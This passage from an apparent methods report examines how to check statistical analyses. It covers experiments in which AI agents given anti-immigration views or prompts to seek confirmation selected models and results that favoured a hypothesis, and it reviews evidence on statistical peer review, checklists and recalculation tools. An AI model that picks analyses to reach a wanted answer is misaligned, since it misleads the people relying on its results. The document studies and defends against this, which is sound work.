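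In the first round, the two sides produced nearly identical results. The results diverged as each agent used earlier ones to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further. In one pair of runs, both agents found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence for the hypothesis and looked no further. The other suspected that differences between countries explained the association and adjusted for them, as a careful statistician might well have asked it to do.

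Reviewers had little chance of seeing this, because they got a summary of the final analysis about as detailed as a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. The human reviewers agreed only weakly, so a pass is not proof that an analysis was sound. But reports from the two sides passed the AI review at similar rates, so sloppy work by one side doesn't explain the gap.

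Newer models may be harder to sway, as the repeat by Gunsilius and colleagues suggested. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents anti-immigration views, which changed the methods the agents chose but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The set-up could also matter, because an agent that must pick a single result has more opportunity to choose a welcome one. Miao and colleagues required each agent to pick one result from 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues let theirs report as many estimates as they liked, and Claude Code averaged 53 per run.

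Bertran and colleagues found a similar division with older models. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible modestly changed how often it found support, while instructing it to seek confirmation had a much larger effect. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking than with the most sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. The auditor removed many faulty runs, but the runs that passed still disagreed, and on television news they disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

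Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. They have AI agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data, then calculate the m-value, which is the share that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If 3 of 100 plausible analyses do, the m-value is 0.03. When they applied this to the human teams' work on immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of plausible analyses, nearly three times the share expected if the teams had picked plausible analyses at random.

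The m-value is only as reliable as the set of analyses used to calculate it, and a list of analytic choices drawn up in advance is likely to be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping such choices, reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI agents' analyses fitted none of the categories in a fixed list. In one case, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

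### Formulaic papers from public health surveys

Some journals may already be receiving papers based on analysis that took little effort. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large American survey that combines interviews with medical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download its data. Suchak and colleagues (2025, *PLOS Biology*) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single disease, and found 341 published over about a decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but there were 33 in 2022 and 190 in 2024 up to early October.

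Each paper may look acceptable by itself. The problem is the same as with the 20 outcomes in the ultrasound trial, but here the tests are spread over many papers and research groups, so no reviewer can count them. If researchers tested 100 factors against 50 diseases and none of the links were real, about 250 of the 5,000 tests would be significant at the 5% level. When Suchak and colleagues corrected a group of depression studies for multiple testing, only about half of the associations remained significant. They also found papers that used only some of the survey's years or participants without a clear justification, which can indicate that the researchers searched for a result.

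It is unknown how much of this increase is the work of AI, because Suchak and colleagues counted publications, and readers can seldom tell from a publication who or what chose the analysis. The increase began in 2022, before most researchers had access to ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, could have used templates and ordinary software. AI would make the work cheaper now. Miao and colleagues used NHANES data for their coffee analyses, and across their four topics an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, 190 analyses would cost about $320.

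## Choosing the checker: what a statistical specialist adds

Without seeded-error experiments on statisticians, the case for using them as reviewers rests on how manuscripts change after statistical review. Altman describes a survey of medical journals from 1993 to 1995 in which about two-thirds of the editors thought that statistical review led to important changes in more than half of the papers reviewed. This is only the editors' opinion, and those who had recruited statisticians were unlikely to say that the effort was wasted.

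### Papers before and after statistical review

The oldest measurements come from JAMA. In their 1966 audit, Schor and Karten judged 28% of papers statistically acceptable, 68% in need of revision and 5% beyond saving. After JAMA introduced statistical review, they repeated the audit on a smaller sample and found 74% acceptable. In a similar comparison at another journal, they reported that the acceptable share rose from 35% to 70%.

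Altman gives two sizes for the first audit, 149 papers in his text and 295 in a table. The percentages in the audit (28%, 68% and 5%) must refer to 149 papers. Counts of 41, 101 and 7 add up to 149 and round to those percentages. For 295 papers, the smallest counts that round to them are 82, 200 and 14, which add up to 296, one too many. The larger number may include papers that had no analysis to judge. To choose journals, Schor and Karten (1966) started from a list of the 67 that doctors read most.

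Chance can't explain a rise from 28% to 74%, since even a second sample of only 50 papers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. But the two samples may not be comparable, because the first covered ten journals and the second apparently only JAMA. *Statistics and ethics in medical research VIII* (Altman, 1981) put JAMA's own starting point at one-third, which makes the rise somewhat smaller. Researchers may also have learned more statistics in the meantime, or sent JAMA better work once they knew a statistician would read it.

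Gardner and Bond avoided this problem by assessing both the submitted and published versions of 45 papers that the BMJ published in the first half of 1988. Smith (1990), one of the journal's editors, reports in *Journalology* that 5 (11%) were acceptable on submission and 38 (84%) on publication. In four of the seven papers still unacceptable at publication, the authors had not dealt adequately with the statistician's criticisms.

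The rise is impressive, but it may not all be due to the statisticians. Authors were also responding to the ordinary reviewers and the editors, and there was no comparison group of papers reviewed without a statistician. Gardner and Bond graded the papers with the same checklist questions that the BMJ's statistical reviewers used, so an author who did what the reviewer asked would score better. They also looked only at published papers, which leaves out any benefit from statisticians stopping bad ones.

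An earlier BMJ study does cover the rejected papers. *Is the statistical assessment of papers submitted to the "British Medical Journal" effective?* (Gardner, Altman and colleagues, 1983) followed 200 submissions that a subject reviewer had already seen. Statistical criticism led directly or indirectly to the rejection of 73, and in 53 of these the statisticians had found serious problems that needed more than minor revision.

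Gardner and colleagues then compared in detail six published papers that a statistician had assessed and six that no statistician had seen. They found little evidence that the assessed papers were better, but with so few papers, this means very little. If five of the six assessed papers had been acceptable and only three of the others, the gap would have been large in practice, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.55). Editors may also have sent the more doubtful papers to the statisticians.

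The Lancet's figures better show what gets past ordinary reviewers, because all 191 papers that Gore and colleagues summarised had already passed conventional review. The statisticians considered 54% acceptable as they stood or after revision, wanted more substantial revision and a second look at 32%, and recommended rejecting 14%. They noted major errors of inference in 48 papers, a quarter of the total. Those papers also had major faults of design or analysis, so rewording alone would not have fixed them. But nobody checked the statisticians' verdicts, and some of their criticisms may have been matters of taste.

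### A randomised trial at a Spanish journal

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly journal published in Barcelona. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) ran the trial on the journal's ordinary submissions and reported it in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. Between May 2004 and March 2005 the journal received 327 research manuscripts. The editors rejected 196 without review, two more dropped out, and the remaining 129 entered the trial.

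Each manuscript went to two clinical reviewers, whom the editors had chosen before the random assignment. A computer program then assigned whether a statistical reviewer would also read the manuscript and whether the clinical reviewers would receive a letter suggesting that they use a reporting guideline. The trial therefore had four groups: neither addition, the statistician alone, the letter alone, or both. This 2×2 factorial design uses every manuscript to estimate both effects. To estimate the effect of a statistician, the researchers compare the two groups that had one with the two that did not.

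Only 21 of the journal's 39 statistical reviewers had degrees in statistics, mathematics or engineering. The other 18 had trained in medicine, biology or psychology and were experts in research methods. The trial therefore tested methodological expertise rather than a degree in statistics.

Two raters scored each manuscript as submitted and again after revision. They used 36 items, each rated from 1 to 5, so the total could run from 36 to 180. They knew which version was revised but not which group the manuscript was in.

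Manuscripts improved by 4.5 and 4.7 points in the two groups without a statistician, and by 9.1 and 11.3 points in the two groups with one. Cobo and colleagues estimated that adding a statistician added 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The letter suggesting a guideline added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which is compatible with no effect.

The statistician made a significant difference to ten of the 36 items. These four improved most:

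| Item | Average score at submission (1 to 5) | Extra improvement with a statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative methods | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| Clear reporting | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Study design | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Reporting of multiple measures | 2.4 | 0.38 |

If statisticians had no effect, about two of the 36 tests would be significant at the 5% level on average, so ten is well above chance. The letter significantly improved two items and worsened two others, which looks much more like chance.

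At submission, papers scored lowest on explaining how large a sample the study needed, with an average of 1.3. Altman had found the same gap at the BMJ a decade earlier.

### How much is 5.5 points?

The 5.5-point improvement is 3.8% of the scale's 144-point range. At submission, manuscripts scored 84.5 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 19, so the improvement is 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a middling manuscript from 50th place in a field of 100 to about 39th. A statistician therefore made the average manuscript somewhat better, but most weak manuscripts would still be weak.

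The published confidence interval also appears to be too narrow. Cobo and colleagues give the standard deviation of the changes in score as 6.4 points. A statistician had read 55 of the manuscripts in the analysis and had not read the other 60, so the standard error of the difference should be about

6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 1.2

The published interval extends only one standard error in each direction. A 95% interval extends 1.96, which gives roughly 3.2 to 7.8 for the statistician's effect, still well above zero. The same correction gives about −1.4 to 3.2 for the guideline letter, so a modest benefit is more plausible than the published figures suggest.

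### Reasons for caution

The trial compared three reviewers with two, so part of the improvement might have come from adding any third reader, as Cobo and colleagues acknowledge. A group with a third clinical reviewer would have settled this, but the trial had none. The largest gains were in methods and design, which suggests that the statistician's expertise mattered. But 23 of the 36 items on the scale concern methods or results, so a statistician had more opportunities than a clinician to raise the score.

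The raters could also sometimes tell whether a statistician had been involved. When they were willing to guess, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cobo was one of the two raters, and a rater who expects statisticians to help may score their manuscripts more generously. But the raters could have beaten chance without being biased. If statisticians improve manuscripts in recognisable ways, for instance by getting authors to add confidence intervals, an honest rater will notice. When the team took the guesses into account, the estimated effect was 5.9 points (3.4 to 8.5).

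The loss of manuscripts from the study is a smaller concern. Fourteen dropped out, mostly because their authors missed the deadline, but they were about as good as the rest at submission. The journal rejected 16 others after review, so there was no revised version to score. The team assumed final scores for these, and different assumptions led to similar conclusions.

These results come from one journal, where the average item scored only 2.3 out of 5 at submission. A journal that receives better manuscripts has less to gain, though it may also have better statisticians.

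The scale's most important limitation is that it rates the research report and not the research, a distinction Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) make in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals*. A high score means that readers have enough detail to judge the study for themselves, but the study may still be wrong.

A trial can be well reported and still use poor methods. In one of the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), Huwiler and colleagues scored 60 reports of randomised trials on a 30-item reporting scale. Some trials had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stopped the treatment, and so preserves the fair comparison that randomisation creates. Others openly excluded patients after randomisation, which can destroy that comparison. The typical reporting score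 was 18 out of 30 for both kinds of trial. A statistician who persuades authors to describe their exclusions therefore improves the report without fixing the analysis.

### The earlier trial and the citation counts

The same team had run a smaller trial at the same journal. *Effect of statistical review on manuscript quality in Medicina Clínica (Barcelona)* (Arnau, Cobo and colleagues, *Medicina Clínica*, 2003) compared clinical review with joint clinical and statistical review. The main result leaned towards joint review but was not statistically significant. The team could analyse only 43 of the 82 manuscripts it had randomised.

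Bruce and colleagues combined the two trials, using only the groups that differed in whether a statistician took part. Across 105 manuscripts, adding a statistician improved the final version by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). This isn't directly comparable with the 0.29 calculated above, which measures the 2007 result against the spread of the submissions. Measured against the spread of the changes, the 2007 result would be 0.86.

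Combining the trials also does little to make the finding more general, since both come from one team and one journal. Bruce and colleagues describe the risk of bias in both as low, although they mark the losses in the earlier trial as a high risk in their table. They found 22 randomised trials of peer review, and only these two tested a statistical reviewer.

The raters who scored quality could partly guess the groups, so the team later used citations, an outcome that requires no rater's judgment. In *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations*, Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues (2019) counted citations to the published articles through the end of 2016. They combined the 2007 trial with one from 2011, in which a senior methodologist proposed changes based on reporting guidelines. Articles that received both a statistical review and a guideline were cited 43% more often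 per year than articles that received neither (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

This result provides little evidence about the effect of statisticians alone, because the combined figure compares articles that had both additions with articles that had neither, and about 86% of its weight comes from the 2011 trial. The 2007 trial allows the two additions to be examined separately. Articles that had only the added statistician averaged 8.4 citations, the same as articles that had the usual review. Articles whose reviewers had received only the guideline letter averaged 10.3, so the ranking by citations was the reverse of the ranking by quality score.

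The citation counts don't show that the letter worked and the statistician didn't. One article in the letter-only group had 89 citations, and without it the group's average drops to about 6.6. Citation counts vary too much for groups of around 25 articles to reveal a moderate effect. They also measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is correct.

### What specialists look at

None of these trials recorded what the statisticians told the authors. *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review* (Day, Schriger and colleagues, 2002) examined reviewers' comments directly. In 1997 the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had begun sending every original research article to one of two methodology reviewers as well as to its regular reviewers. Day and colleagues sorted each comment from 125 reviews by the two specialists and 68 by regular reviewers, all from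 1999, into one of 99 types.

Both specialists commented most often on the presentation of results (33% of comments for one, 28% for the other), followed by study methods for one and statistical methods for the other. Of the regular reviewers' comments, 45% were unrelated to methods or statistics. Most of these reviewers did not know that a specialist would also read the paper, so they had no reason to leave the methods to someone else.

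The specialists therefore added something the regular reviewers did not. But when both commented on methods, they often contradicted each other. Day and colleagues classified the comments and did not check who was right. An author can't follow contradictory instructions, so someone with the authority to decide has to read the two reports side by side.

Some journals have tried to get the same benefit by asking their ordinary reviewers to pay attention to statistics. The guideline letter at *Medicina Clínica* was one attempt, and it did little. *Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (Garcia-Costa, Forte and colleagues, 2022) examined another, using 27,467 manuscripts submitted to four Royal Society journals. Three of the journals had a question about the statistical analysis on their review form. A computer counted the different statistical terms in each manuscript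 before and after review, and having the question on the form made no significant difference to how that count changed.

This is weak evidence, because only one journal lacked the question and that journal may have differed in other ways. A manuscript can also gain statistical vocabulary without becoming more correct. Garcia-Costa and colleagues found that manuscripts gained more statistical terms when more than two reviewers had read them, which is a further reason to suspect that some of the improvement in the Spanish trial came from having a third reader.

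### Choosing who checks an AI-generated analysis

The safest inference from these studies is that a methods specialist should check AI-generated analysis alongside a subject expert, not in place of one. The trial tested that arrangement, and the comments in Day's study suggest that the two notice different things. Someone who knows the survey behind the immigration study will recognise an income of 999,996 as a missing answer, while a statistician may see only a few very rich respondents. A subject expert, in turn, may not notice that the agent has treated repeated measurements on one person as measurements of different people.

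The benefit that the Spanish trial measured may be smaller for an AI-generated analysis. Much of what the statisticians did was get authors to describe their work properly. An AI agent will produce a long, orderly description on request, and its log can supply whatever the description leaves out. A specialist would then spend less time asking for missing details and more time judging whether the analysis suits the question. That judgment is probably the more valuable part of the work, but no trial has measured its benefit.

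Whoever commissions the check should also give the specialist the log, the data and the original prompt, not just the finished report. Statistically trained reviewers passed most of the AI-written reports in Miao and colleagues' experiment, but they had only a summary of the final analysis, so they could not have seen the 99 other models that each agent had fitted.

In 1981, Altman advised journals not to reserve statistical specialists for complicated analyses. He noted that the papers that caused the most trouble were usually those with simple statistics, which editors had thought did not need formal review. To save the statisticians' time, he recommended sending them only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted. For AI-generated analysis, the equivalent would be to send the specialist the results that somebody intends to act on, however simple the method.

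The specialist should also see the corrected version. When JAMA introduced statistical review, a quarter of its published papers still fell short, and Altman blamed this mainly on the journal's failure to return revised papers to the same statistician. The risk may be greater with an AI agent. Human authors usually change the passage that the reviewer criticised, but an agent that reruns an analysis to fix one fault may also change several other choices, which a checker who looks only at the requested correction would miss.

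The two checkers will sometimes disagree about methods, as they did in emergency medicine, so it helps to decide beforehand who will settle disagreements. Preferably, this should not be the person who asked for the analysis, because they may be hoping for a particular answer.

Nearly half of the reviewers in the Spanish trial had come to methods from another field, so the trial gives no reason to insist that a checker have a statistics degree. Testing candidates would be more informative than looking at their certificates. An employer could take a set of AI-generated analyses that careful checking has shown to be sound, plant errors of design, analysis and interpretation in half of them, and give candidates the whole set without revealing which analyses were altered. This would measure each candidate's sensitivity and specificity. If some candidates were subject experts with no special training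 in methods, the results would also show how much better the specialists are at finding errors, which fifty years of statistical review have not established.

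## Giving the checker a list: when checklists work

A checklist is an easy way to help a checker who is not a specialist. Reviewers in the seeded-error experiments tended to look at what they habitually check, and a list can direct them to the rest. At *Medicina Clínica*, a letter suggesting a reporting guideline did little to improve the manuscripts, while similar lists have had clear effects elsewhere. The difference depends less on what the lists contain than on whether somebody has to answer every item and whether the answers reach a person who can change the manuscript.

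### Reminding reviewers

The best evidence on reminders comes from two randomised trials in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023). The first took place at seven journals, including The BMJ and PLOS ONE, and covered manuscripts reporting randomised trials. For half of the manuscripts, the editorial office sent reviewers an extra email once they had agreed to review. The email listed ten important items from the CONSORT guideline that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each and a request to check them and ask for anything missing. The second trial tested the same approach at BMJ Open for trial protocols, which set out a trial's methods in advance, using ten items from the SPIRIT guideline.

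In the 243 trial reports that the journals later published, authors had adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items if the reviewers had received the email and 66.6% if they had not, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In the 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). Both intervals are narrow enough to make a gain of even one item in ten unlikely.

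The emails failed even though the protocols had plenty of omissions for reviewers to find. Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid reviewers are unwilling to take on another task, and that they know the guidelines no better than the authors do. We can't tell from the published articles whether the reviewers ignored the email or the authors ignored the reviewers.

A reminder works only if the reviewer reads it, checks the items and writes down what is missing, and the author then supplies the missing information. If each of these four steps happened 60% of the time, independently of the others, authors would repair only 13% of the omissions (0.6⁴).

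Giving reviewers a relevant fact may not be enough either. Speich and colleagues cite a 2022 trial by Jones and colleagues, who told reviewers which primary outcome had been registered for each trial under review. The primary outcome is the main result a trial sets out to measure, and researchers enter it in a public registry so that they can't quietly replace it. Published outcomes matched the registry no more often when reviewers had this information.

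### Writing the requests for the author

The Spanish team that had tested statistical reviewers tried a more direct approach in its next trial, published in 2011. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues describe how Cobo, a senior statistician, checked 92 papers that had passed conventional review at *Medicina Clínica* against the appropriate reporting guidelines. He wrote about 13 numbered requests per paper, spending a little over an hour on each paper, including the reading. In one request he asked for an explanation of the sample size, and in another he asked which of the many relationships examined were hypotheses from the start. The team randomly assigned 51 papers to receive these requests along with the ordinary reviews, and 41 to receive the ordinary reviews alone.

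Raters who did not know which papers had received the extra requests scored overall quality from 1 to 5 before and after revision. The score rose for 43% of those papers and 20% of the others. But the main analysis, which compared the size of the improvement, gave a difference of 0.25 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), so the trial did not clearly establish a benefit. The percentages look more impressive partly because they don't account for starting scores, which were slightly lower for the papers with extra requests and left them more room to improve.

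Four papers in the comparison group received the extra requests by mistake. When Cobo and colleagues grouped the papers by the reviews each actually received, the difference rose to 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63). That comparison is less reliable because it no longer follows the random assignment exactly.

Authors complied less fully with the requests based on guidelines (an average rating of 2.70 out of 5) than with the ordinary reviewers' suggestions (3.08). Some of the guideline requests probably came too late. Authors who recruited their patients without calculating a sample size can only admit it in the revision.

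A smaller trial at BMJ Open had a clearer result. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomised 24 manuscripts reporting randomised trials. For half of them, a PhD student with a background in statistics checked for eight core CONSORT items and wrote a request for each gap, with an example of adequate wording. The editor included these requests in the decision letter.

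After revision, the manuscripts with these requests adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, against 5.68 for the rest. The difference was 1.43 items after adjusting for starting scores (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), or about 18% of the list. Authors revised nine manuscripts in each group. Six of the nine with requests ended up reporting all eight items adequately. Only one in the other group did, and it had already done so before revision.

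The trial was small, and the journal rejected six of the manuscripts, so Blanco and colleagues had to assume their final scores. When those six were excluded, the difference was 1.75 items. The raters also scored the same eight items that the student had asked for, which favours the intervention. The trial therefore provides good evidence that authors will supply a missing detail when an editor names it in a letter, but no evidence about the parts of the manuscript that were not on the list.

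The student did not work for the journal, but Blanco and colleagues think trained editorial staff could do the same work. It suits them because it involves checking what a manuscript contains, which takes familiarity with the guideline more than advanced statistics.

### Checklists that authors complete themselves

Many journals save effort by having authors fill in the checklist. All 24 manuscripts in Blanco's trial had a completed CONSORT checklist at submission, but at that stage they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight core items on average. An author can write a page number beside an item even if the passage on that page omits half of what the item requires.

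Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested this practice in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, which randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal asked half of the authors to complete the checklist for ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments, and to give the page where each item appeared. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and a manuscript went ahead even if its authors ignored two requests for the form.

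Trained assessors later examined the 672 papers that the journal accepted. None met all 38 parts of the guideline. That was a very demanding target, but the checklist also made little difference to the typical paper, which met 39.5% of the relevant parts with it and 36.8% without it. Only one part improved significantly. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept, such as their food and lighting, rose from 52% to 74%. Researchers can easily add these details to a finished manuscript, but they can't go back and randomise their animals.

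The Nature journals had more success. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist during revision, and put considerable effort into working with them on it. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares animal studies from before and after the change on four points: randomisation, blinding (keeping the researchers unaware of which animals received the treatment), sample size calculations and excluded animals. The share of papers that covered all four rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16%. In papers on similar topics from other publishers, it stayed at about 1%.

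This was not a randomised comparison, so something else at the Nature journals, such as stricter editing in general, may have contributed. Two other studies, also observational, point the same way. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compares 80 animal studies in *Nature* and *Cell*. Reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size estimates improved at least three times as much at *Nature* as at *Cell*, which had no checklist. In *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, software scored papers on similar criteria. *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points within a few years. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published several reports calling for greater rigour, but its average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

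A list might help authors more if they had it while writing. In an earlier experiment, students wrote better trial reports with a writing tool based on CONSORT, but under controlled conditions. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tested templates with ordinary researchers. Authors with a template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for authors who only received a recommendation to use a guideline, a difference of 7 percentage points (confidence interval −5 to 18). Only 37 of the 130 authors who joined the trial sent in a manuscript, so it doesn't settle whether templates help.

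### Making the checker answer every item

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) describes COBPeer, an online tool that breaks each of eight CONSORT topics into bullet points. For every bullet point, the user must answer yes or no to whether the manuscript contains the information. A single "no" marks the whole topic as incomplete.

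For the ninth item, the user looks up the trial in its registry, compares the registered primary outcome with the one in the manuscript, and records whether the outcome has changed. They can also answer that they can't tell. The tool then generates a report for the authors that lists what is missing.

The users were 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After an online training module, each assessed one manuscript and was told to spend no more than 30 minutes on it. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with the reports that the journals' own reviewers had written on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers decided which items were deficient.

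| Eight CONSORT topics | Novices with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (deficient items flagged) | 86% | 20% |
| Specificity (adequate items left alone) | 61% | 77% |

Usual review left 77% of the adequate items alone and flagged the other 23%. The journals' reviewers were therefore about as likely to complain about an adequate item as about a deficient one, so their comments didn't help an editor tell the two apart. This was true even though Chauvin and colleagues pooled the comments of all of a manuscript's reviewers, 2.5 on average, and compared them with those of one novice.

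The list does not account for the whole difference. The novices had been trained for this one task and knew they were in a study, while the journals' reviewers had a whole manuscript to judge and had not been asked to look for these items. Anyone organising a check can still learn from these differences, because a narrow task with compulsory answers let beginners find omissions that experienced reviewers mostly passed over.

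The novices' lower specificity is partly due to different standards. The experienced researchers called an item deficient only if the omission would seriously hinder someone combining the trial with others in a systematic review. Under the tool's rules, one missing bullet point made an item deficient, so some of the "false" flags must have pointed to real but minor omissions.

Splitting an item into bullet points also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a manuscript covers all five bullet points of an item, and a checker wrongly answers "no" to each one 10% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the checker will wrongly flag the item 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

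### When most of the items are sound

Whether a specificity of 61% is tolerable depends on how many of the items are deficient. Take a manuscript in which 4 of the 8 items are deficient. A novice with the tool would on average flag

- 4 × 0.86 ≈ 3.4 deficient items
- 4 × 0.39 ≈ 1.6 adequate items

About two flags in three would be right. Authors who receive five requests, one or two of them unnecessary, lose little time by answering them all. In the study, slightly fewer items were deficient, and 59% of flags across all nine items were right (352 of 593), compared with 38% in usual review (80 of 211).

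Now apply the same rates to an AI-generated analysis with 100 steps, 5 of them wrong. The checker would flag

- 5 × 0.86 = 4.3 wrong steps
- 95 × 0.39 ≈ 37 correct steps

Precision falls to about 10%, even though the checker is as good as before. This second case is only an illustration, because the rates come from novices looking for omissions in trial reports, and nobody knows what they would be for people looking for wrong steps in an agent's log.

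The flags would still help a second checker concentrate on about 41 steps, since the 59 or so without a flag would contain fewer than one error on average. But the checker would have to work through about ten flags for each real error.

In the second case, specificity would have to be about 95% for half of the flags to be right. The novices in the COBPeer study reached that level on one item, trial registration, where they found 89% of the deficient manuscripts and left alone 95% of the adequate ones. Although only 18 of the 119 manuscripts were deficient on this item, the percentages imply that 16 of the novices' 21 flags were right.

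The item on harms (a treatment's unwanted effects) was at the other extreme, with a specificity of 8%. The novices flagged 113 of the 119 manuscripts, so a flag on this item was almost no use to an editor. The items probably differ because a registration number is either in the manuscript or not, while a reader can nearly always find some detail about harms that the authors could have added. A list for long analyses should therefore favour questions that a checker can settle by looking up a fact.

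Vague questions also make checkers disagree. Hair and colleagues had two trained assessors answer every question about every paper. The assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species, but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Any checklist should still cover the unit of analysis (patients or legs, in Altman's example), but evidently with different wording.

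### Complete reporting and correct analysis

These studies measured almost nothing but the completeness of reporting. Completeness matters, since Altman lacked the information to judge 37 of the 100 BMJ papers he examined. But a manuscript that clearly describes a mistaken analysis can still satisfy a reporting guideline.

The results from the Nature journals illustrate the gap. A paper met the requirement on blinding if the researchers reported whether they had used it. After the checklist was introduced, 42 papers reported blinding and another 73 complied by stating that there had been none. That disclosure helps readers treat the results of those 73 papers with more caution, but it doesn't improve the experiments. The share of relevant papers with a correction for multiple testing rose only from 54% to 57%.

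Some of Cobo's requests went beyond reporting. For example, when authors had divided a continuous measurement into categories, he asked them to check whether a different cut-off would give the same results. This check can expose a conclusion that depends on an arbitrary choice, and authors can't satisfy the request by rewording a sentence. The trial did not measure the effect of such requests separately.

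COBPeer also compares the manuscript with the registry, a record the authors made earlier, so it can detect changes as well as missing text. The primary outcome had changed in 36 of the 119 manuscripts. The novices caught 22 of these changes and the usual reviewers caught 4.

The novices also raised 19 false alarms about the other 83 manuscripts, against 2 for the usual reviewers. The contrast with the trial by Jones and colleagues is still suggestive, because their reviewers were given the registered outcome, whereas Chauvin and colleagues made the novices compare it with the manuscript's and record an answer. But Jones and colleagues measured whether published articles changed, while Chauvin and colleagues measured only whether the checker noticed a discrepancy.

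### A list for AI-generated analysis

Completeness is probably a poor guide to the quality of an AI-generated analysis, because an agent can write a paragraph for every item in a guideline and fill in the checklist too. The agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment could have correctly stated the outcome, the method and the sample size without mentioning the 99 models they did not choose.

For each item, the checker should therefore establish a second fact from a source other than the report. No trial has tested this kind of list on AI-generated analysis. The examples below apply the principle behind the registry comparison to the errors from earlier sections.

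| What the report should state | What the checker should also establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The main outcome | It is the outcome chosen before the analysis began | The original prompt and any plan saved with it |
| The number of observations | They are separate people, not repeated measurements of the same people | The data and the code |
| Any correction for multiple tests | It covers every test the agent ran, including those missing from the report | The logs of all runs |
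| Which cases the agent excluded | The agent chose the exclusions before seeing how they changed the result | The order of commands in the log |
| The conclusion | It follows from a rule set in advance | The plan and the full set of estimates |

The first and last rows need a plan written before the analysis. The agent can propose it, but only before it has access to the data, and the person commissioning the work should keep a copy that the agent can't edit. A plan the agent writes partway through a run is a weak substitute, because by then it may already have seen some results.

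For each item, the checker should have to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and cite the line of code or log that supports the answer. A tick is easy to give without looking, as the authors' own checklists showed, but a citation lets a second person verify the answer in a minute. Each "no" or "cannot tell" should then become a specific written request to whoever can rerun the agent, as it did for the authors at BMJ Open.

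Before adopting the list, two people should try it separately on the same few analyses, including some that careful checking has shown to be sound. If they often give different answers to an item, it needs rewording. If they flag an item in nearly every sound analysis, as the novices did with harms, it will take more attention than it saves.

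## Recomputing results from reported numbers, data and code

Recalculation leaves little room for opinion, whereas two careful readers can disagree about whether a paper describes a treatment's harms in enough detail. Simple arithmetic shows, for example, that 20 whole numbers cannot average 3.47. Some checks need only the numbers printed in a paper and take seconds, while rerunning a study from its data and code can occupy a team for weeks.

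### P-values that do not match their tests

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as three numbers: a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what we would expect if there were no effect; the degrees of freedom, which depend mostly on the sample size; and the p-value. The first two determine the third, so a free program called statcheck can search an article for such results, recalculate each p-value and flag any that don't match the reported value.

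Suppose a paper reports t = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. The usual, two-sided p-value for those numbers is 0.068, so statcheck would flag the result. It would also mark the error as gross, because the correct value lies on the other side of 0.05.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* applied the program to more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that didn't match, and one in eight contained a gross error that may have changed a conclusion. These are shares of papers, and most individual p-values were probably correct. If every paper reports 15 p-values and each has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, about half of the papers will contain a mistake.

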